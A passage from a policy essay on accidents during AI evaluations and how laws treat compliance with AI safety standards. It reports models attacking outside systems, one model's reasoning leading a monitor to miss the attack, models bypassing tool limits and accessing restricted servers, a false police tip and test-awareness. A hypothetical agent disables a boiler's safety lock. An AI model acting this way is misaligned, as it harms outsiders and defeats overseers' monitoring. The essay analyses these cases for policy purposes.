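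These accidents also exposed dangers that ordinary testing had missed. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even afterwards, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

AISI repeated its exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

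Newer models do better in Anthropic's own reconstruction, but the reason is uncertain. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain some of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved or become more aware of being tested.

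### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server it should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data and bypassed limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

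Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did not mislead an investigation, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already paused outside cyber tests over the summer and resumed them under new conditions. AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned exercises.

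A sealed simulation protects outsiders, but it may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Evaluators who want realistic results without endangering anyone will have to build much better simulations.

### Does the law cover research?

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters described on 4 December. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. It also reported that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research.

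The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but it still covers testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never intended a real-world test, since the exercises were supposed to be isolated. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would oddly exempt a company that connected its model to the open internet by accident while covering one that carefully planned such a test.

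The argument is also weaker for models already on sale. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the false tip. Even if the exclusion covers a test, it does not excuse breaking other laws, such as those on unauthorised access to computers. But those laws often require intent, and nobody at either company seems to have intended a break-in.

### A limit measured by perplexity

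Even if simulations improve, developers still have to decide what to measure. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

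Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each next word, or piece of a word. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, if a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

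Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. This measurement has an advantage over alignment tests because there is no staged situation for the model to recognise. A company can also track the number over many years. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they could help its competitors.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

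OpenAI's data support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that openly available models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best openly available models overall. If this result holds for the leading companies, a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything the cap did not cover.

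Companies normally want a high score on a test, but a company close to a perplexity limit would want its model to look slightly worse at predicting text than it was. It might game the test through its choice of training data or test passages. Mowshowitz notes that scores already vary with how a model divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare. Britain's Class 0 fire grade could also be gamed, because it missed the plastic inside a panel.

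Somebody would therefore have to choose the test passages, keep them secret and check each company's calculation, and the proposal does not yet have a body to do this. Kaplan describes a version in which each company commits to the limits individually, which would be legally safer than a joint agreement of the kind alleged in the subscribers' lawsuit.

### Who answers for a bad test?

Accountability for a shared AI evaluation depends partly on whether the test itself did damage or failed to reveal a danger. When a test damages an outsider's systems, the victim does not need to rely on the special rules for standard setters, because the evaluator who built the exercise and the developer who supplied a model with reduced safeguards may each have been directly careless.

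Anthropic and the evaluator would probably share responsibility in a lawsuit over the incidents at Anthropic's partner. The evaluator is the more obvious one to blame, because it left the connection open. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic's September finding that the models themselves had been reckless makes it even harder to blame only the evaluator. In an American negligence case, a victim who lost data or money would have a harder time than one who was physically injured.

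AISI's position is different because it is a public body and had allowed internet access on purpose. It could argue that officials need discretion to decide how to test dangerous technology. That argument justifies allowing access better than it justifies the lack of live monitoring to stop a model that misused that access. AISI (2026) now accepts that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

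Responsibility is harder to assign when a test misses a danger, as when an evaluator finds nothing wrong with a model that later injures someone. The evaluator examined a particular model, so it is closer to TÜV Rheinland than to an association that writes general advice. It would have a good defence if it had explained the limits of its test and promised no more than it delivered. The developer would then be more exposed to liability, because it decided to release the model knowing that the test might be unreliable. After the reports of 2026, no leading developer can plausibly claim not to know that models recognise tests.

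Whoever writes a testing protocol is usually the hardest party to hold responsible. AISI lets others use its software but does not control how they use it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes its work will inform formal standards. On these facts, AISI resembles the American tyre and roof-truss associations, which owed the victims no duty.

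Anthropic has more control over the protocol it wrote in August. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to isolating the test by default, checking the isolation before each evaluation, confirming that the exercise has a solution, stating what is off limits, and monitoring the model as it works. These rules are sensible, but if one turned out to be unsafe, all of Anthropic's cyber evaluators might repeat the mistake, and they could fairly say that they had to accept the rules to get access. Anthropic would then look much more like the blood bank association in *Snyder* than like a company that merely published a suggestion.

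### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can catch a developer's mistakes only if the developer gives them enough access and its staff feel free to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile these conditions can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

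The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and working with an evaluator does not automatically give a researcher permission to share them all. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator important information. Either way, if other employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably tell evaluators less.

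Clear rules written in advance would help. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that lets its employees share confidential information about the four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This is better than leaving each employee to guess what they may share. But the agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could still refuse an extension under the agreement.

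## Laws that reward following an AI standard

Developers would have more reason to let outsiders test their models if passing the tests protected them in court. Some American lawmakers have proposed such protection, and European law already provides a limited form of it. The details of these laws matter most to people hurt by a danger that the standard left out.

### From evidence to immunity

Unless a statute says otherwise, following a standard is only evidence of reasonable care, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, and the jury decides whether a careful developer would have done more.

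A legislature can go further and create a rebuttable presumption. The court then assumes that a company that followed the standard is not liable unless the victim proves otherwise. How much this protects the company depends on what proof the law accepts. In a 2021 Texas case against Toyota, the victim could overcome the presumption with evidence that a federal car safety standard did not adequately protect the public.

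Under a full safe harbour, complying with the standard defeats a liability claim. For example, a Michigan statute made drug manufacturers "not liable" for drugs that the federal regulator had approved, with a few exceptions. The state's supreme court applied the statute in 2003.

Displacement, which American lawyers call preemption, means that federal law overrides state law, sometimes including the law under which a victim sues. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to argue that her car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint while airbags were still new. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the regulator had approved the label. Detailed federal rules do not displace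 injury claims unless Congress intended them to or the claims conflict with the rules.

### What 107 lawsuits show

To find out how American courts treat standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability". They checked the results by hand and collected 107 relevant cases. They then gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro their case survey and detailed outlines, and asked it to look for more patterns and write a first draft of the findings and the discussion of AI. They revised that draft themselves.

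They disclose all this and print some of their prompts, including one warning the model that it had cited a nonexistent case or quotation. At least one error seems to remain. A footnote merges *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, which the article cites separately elsewhere, into one case.

The main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose a case. Courts ask whether the standard applied to the kind of defendant and risk involved, and whether it existed at the time. A Mississippi court refused to accept an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry widely knew in 1974, but another court let a victim use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible.

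Pennsylvania is stricter with manufacturers. Its supreme court held in 2023 that they may not use compliance with a safety standard to defend a product's design in a strict liability case, because strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how the manufacturer behaved. Elsewhere, compliance often helps a company avoid punitive damages, even if it still has to compensate the victim.

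The survey covers only reported decisions, so it misses disputes that settled without one, and Hurwitz and Lu say the sample is neither comprehensive nor suitable for statistical analysis. "Almost never" is therefore their reading of the cases, not a measured rate. Their reading still fits the *Restatement* on product liability, which treats compliance with a safety statute as relevant but not decisive.

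Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will first matter in court as evidence, mostly when expert witnesses use them to explain what a competent developer would have done. Most standards that courts know grew out of years of accidents and engineering practice, whereas AI standards are arriving before either has accumulated. Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that judges will defer to AI developers as they do to doctors, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession. If they are right, developers will not get the protection that California gave the San Diego blood bank in *N.N.V.* The prediction is plausible, but legislatures can change the outcome by passing laws that make AI standards more than evidence.

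### Europe's presumption of conformity

When a developer follows "harmonised standards", the EU's AI Act requires regulators to presume that its system meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption of conformity applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The code of practice for general-purpose models does not create this presumption, and developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is available.

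If a harmonised standard is defective, an EU country or the European Parliament can formally object to it. The Commission then consults a committee and decides whether to restrict or withdraw the published reference, which would remove some or all of the presumption. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard. National authorities can separately act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. But an injured person cannot formally object to the standard and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

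In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered how such a presumption affects private lawsuits. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on a layer of crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the building cracked. Irish law required the stone to be of merchantable quality, and a harmonised standard covered that type of stone.

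The Court held that an Irish judge did not have to presume that stone made to the standard was of merchantable quality. The directive's presumption existed to let construction products move freely between EU countries, and it did not settle whether a seller had kept its contract. The case was about an older directive and a contract, but the same reasoning suggests that the AI Act's presumption would not defeat an injured person's claim for damages.

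The Court also held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it, because the Commission requests and supervises the work and EU law gives the result legal effects. This might one day support a claim against the Commission for publishing a dangerous standard. Official discretion would be an obstacle to such a claim, as it would be to one over the code of practice.

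### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people injured by AI to get compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The victim must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

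Under the directive, a product that breaks a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Meeting every requirement does not create a presumption that the product is free of defects.

A manufacturer has a defence if complying with "legal requirements" caused the defect. An AI developer might argue that a harmonised standard is a legal requirement, since *James Elliott* made such standards part of EU law. The argument is weak, because developers are free to meet the AI Act in other ways. It would be stronger if regulators accepted only the standard in practice, and Verbruggen points out that public authorities can make a formally voluntary standard mandatory in this way. Even then, a standard that merely fails to mention a danger does not stop developers from guarding against it.

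Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot use this defence just because the committee behind the standard was unaware of the danger. Even if a product was certified at release, developers remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates, or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update, while the product is under their control.

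Like its 1985 predecessor, the directive does not cover the bodies that write standards. But victims will rarely need to sue one unless the developer cannot pay.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI injuries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December, none of which Congress has passed. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

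| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Effect on injury claims | Effect on state AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No immunity reported | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with approval required before release | No immunity reported | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Leaves stronger laws in place |
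| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that register with the government | Would restrict orders to stop a model | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| California's SB 813 (early version) | Private certifiers approved by the attorney general | Certified developers get a defence | None, since it is a state bill |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. A June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July still aimed for uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws,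 and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Trahan addresses liability in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. A developer with federal approval might argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a state jury should not be able to find fault with a model the government has approved. The victim would rely on *Wyeth*. Congress could avoid years of argument by stating in the bill that approval does not affect claims for damages.

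The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. It would let the government set the safety standards itself and punish violations with civil penalties. Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

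The White House is moving faster. It has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that met SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found such an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

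*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects objections to the bill. The bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress required them to hold a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Edelman suspected something similar of TRUSTe.

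The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so any gap in the statute would remain until Congress acted again.

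Involving a court could help prevent a government from halting a company's main product to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim describes Anthropic as a past target of the executive branch. But a right to appeal to a judge after an emergency order would also protect developers, without making the public wait for the judge's decision. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security and containment failures.

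Anthropic has defended the proposals as "sensible policies", but conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. As reported, the draft restricts orders to suspend a model but does not bar claims for damages, which leaves an injured person better off than a full safe harbour would.

### A defence for certified models

An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, came closer to a safe harbour. Developers could have sought certification for their AI models from private organisations approved by the attorney general. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence.

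A defence in court is worth more than a privacy seal, especially to a developer with a risky model, so the adverse selection that Edelman described could have been worse here. The attorney general's control over who could certify would have limited this problem only if the attorney general had the expertise to recognise a bad certifier.

### An injury the standard did not anticipate

Suppose a landlord buys an AI agent to manage a block of flats. The agent runs on a model certified under an industry standard, which tests whether a model helps with weapons or hacking or gives harmful advice, but not whether an agent will override the safety controls on household equipment. A gas boiler detects a fault and locks itself off. The agent has instructions to keep the flats warm, so it bypasses the lock and restarts the boiler. Carbon monoxide from the boiler leaves a tenant with brain damage and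 $2 million in losses. The certifier followed its procedure exactly, and the landlord had no warning.

If the certificate is only evidence, the tenant has a good case against the developer. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions, they had usually worked around restrictions, so a developer should have foreseen something like this. The developer can show the jury its certificate, but the jury can still decide that the developer should have run another test.

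The result under a rebuttable presumption depends on the wording. Hurwitz and Lu describe another Michigan rule that protects a product only if it met standards relevant to the injury. That rule would not help this developer, since the standard did not cover household equipment. If the law instead presumed that every certified model was reasonably safe, the tenant would have to prove the standard inadequate. She might succeed, but she would need expert witnesses and probably the developer's internal documents.

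A full safe harbour ends her claim against the developer. The certifier did everything the standard required and had no warning like the missing gel purchases at PIP. Most American courts would find that the standard setter owed her no duty, and even under *Meneely* she would need evidence that it knew of the danger. She and whoever pays for her care then bear the whole $2 million, although the danger was foreseeable and a test could have found it.

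| Legal effect | Does the developer pay? | If not, who bears the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of care | Probably | |
| Presumption limited to risks the standard covers | Probably | |
| Presumption for every certified model | Only if the tenant proves the standard inadequate | The tenant |
| Full safe harbour | No | The tenant |
| Federal law displaces injury claims | No, though a regulator might fine it | The tenant |
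| EU Product Liability Directive | Very probably | |

Displacement leaves the same gap if Congress overrides state injury claims without creating a federal one, because any fine would go to the government, not the tenant. If Congress overrides only state safety regulations, she can still sue. The SAFE AI Act would help her directly, because she is a third party and nobody intended the agent to restart a faulty boiler.

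These rules also affect whether the developer looks for the danger. Suppose the test missing from the standard would cost $5 million and prevent injuries worth $20 million. If victims recover 60% of their losses, a developer that skips the test pays $12 million in damages on average, so running the test saves money. If a presumption cuts recoveries to 20%, the developer pays $4 million in damages and saves $1 million overall by skipping the test. Under a full safe harbour, it saves the whole $5 million. The calculation ignores legal fees and reputation, but every developer that follows the standard faces the same incentive, so perhaps none will run the test.

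### Certainty against frozen standards

A reward can still be worth its cost if it persuades careless companies to adopt a good standard. If the standard prevents these companies from causing $50 million of other injuries, the public gains even though the missing test costs it $20 million. Small developers may benefit most from a clear rule, since they cannot afford a long trial over what counted as reasonable care. A clear rule also helps insurers set premiums.

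But the reward gives companies a reason to keep the standard as it is. When a 20-year-old code protects a boiler manufacturer, boilers have at least not changed much since it was written. AI agents gained new ways to cause harm within months in 2026, so a standard that was thorough in January could have been out of date by the summer. Companies that helped write the standard would have a financial interest in opposing a new test, because it would cost money and might suggest that the old standard had been inadequate.

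A presumption limited to the dangers that a standard tests for would keep much of the benefit. A developer that ran a recognised test for help with biological weapons would get some protection if an attacker later found a way past it. It would get none if its AI caused harm by restarting a boiler. Developers would find this less attractive than immunity, so fewer might seek certification voluntarily. Lawmakers could make up for that by requiring evaluations, as the three bills in Congress would.

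### Repairing a defective standard

*Meneely* in effect gave a standard setter a duty to act on a known danger, but the ruling came after a teenager was paralysed. A statute could require standard setters to correct a standard or publish a warning within a fixed time of receiving credible evidence of a danger. Any developer that learns of the danger should lose its protection at once, even before the standard is corrected. Otherwise it could keep relying on a test it knows is inadequate.

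Giving the legal protection an expiry date would help with dangers that nobody has reported. If the protection lapses after a year unless the standard setter reviews the standard, companies that want to keep it have a reason to get the review done. Anthropic has revised its safety policy five times since February 2026, so annual reviews do not seem excessive. They could become a formality, though, as when TÜV Rheinland three times renewed its approval of PIP, a French company that was using unapproved silicone in its breast implants.

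Standard setters also need to hear about accidents. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to report incidents. The 72-hour rule in Anthropic's draft would not have helped the tenant's neighbours, because it covers only imminent mass harm that an evaluator discovers. A useful system would cover single injuries and near misses, and send the reports to whoever writes the tests. Compulsory reporting would also make it harder for a standard setter to avoid a duty by staying ignorant.

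Licensing evaluators addresses a different weakness, their dependence on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. It proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide independent funding. This would go further than the British government's plan to license construction certifiers, because an evaluator's income would not depend on the developer's approval. But even an honest and expert evaluator would have certified the model in the boiler example if its only job was to apply the standard. Evaluators therefore also need the power to refuse a certificate over a danger the standard does not mention.

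Compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable developer could pay compensation, which PIP could not do. It would not help victims if a safe harbour defeated their claims, because liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable. Insurers may also struggle with shared standards, since one test missing from a standard could lead to simultaneous claims against every developer that follows it. They would probably cap their payments or ask the government to cover the largest losses.

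If lawmakers do want a full safe harbour, they could pair it with a compensation fund that pays victims without requiring proof of fault. Congress did something similar for childhood vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and injured people must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. An AI fund would be harder to run, because injuries would vary much more and it would often be unclear whether a model had caused them. A flat levy would also give developers little reason to be careful, so the charge would have to rise for those whose models hurt more people.
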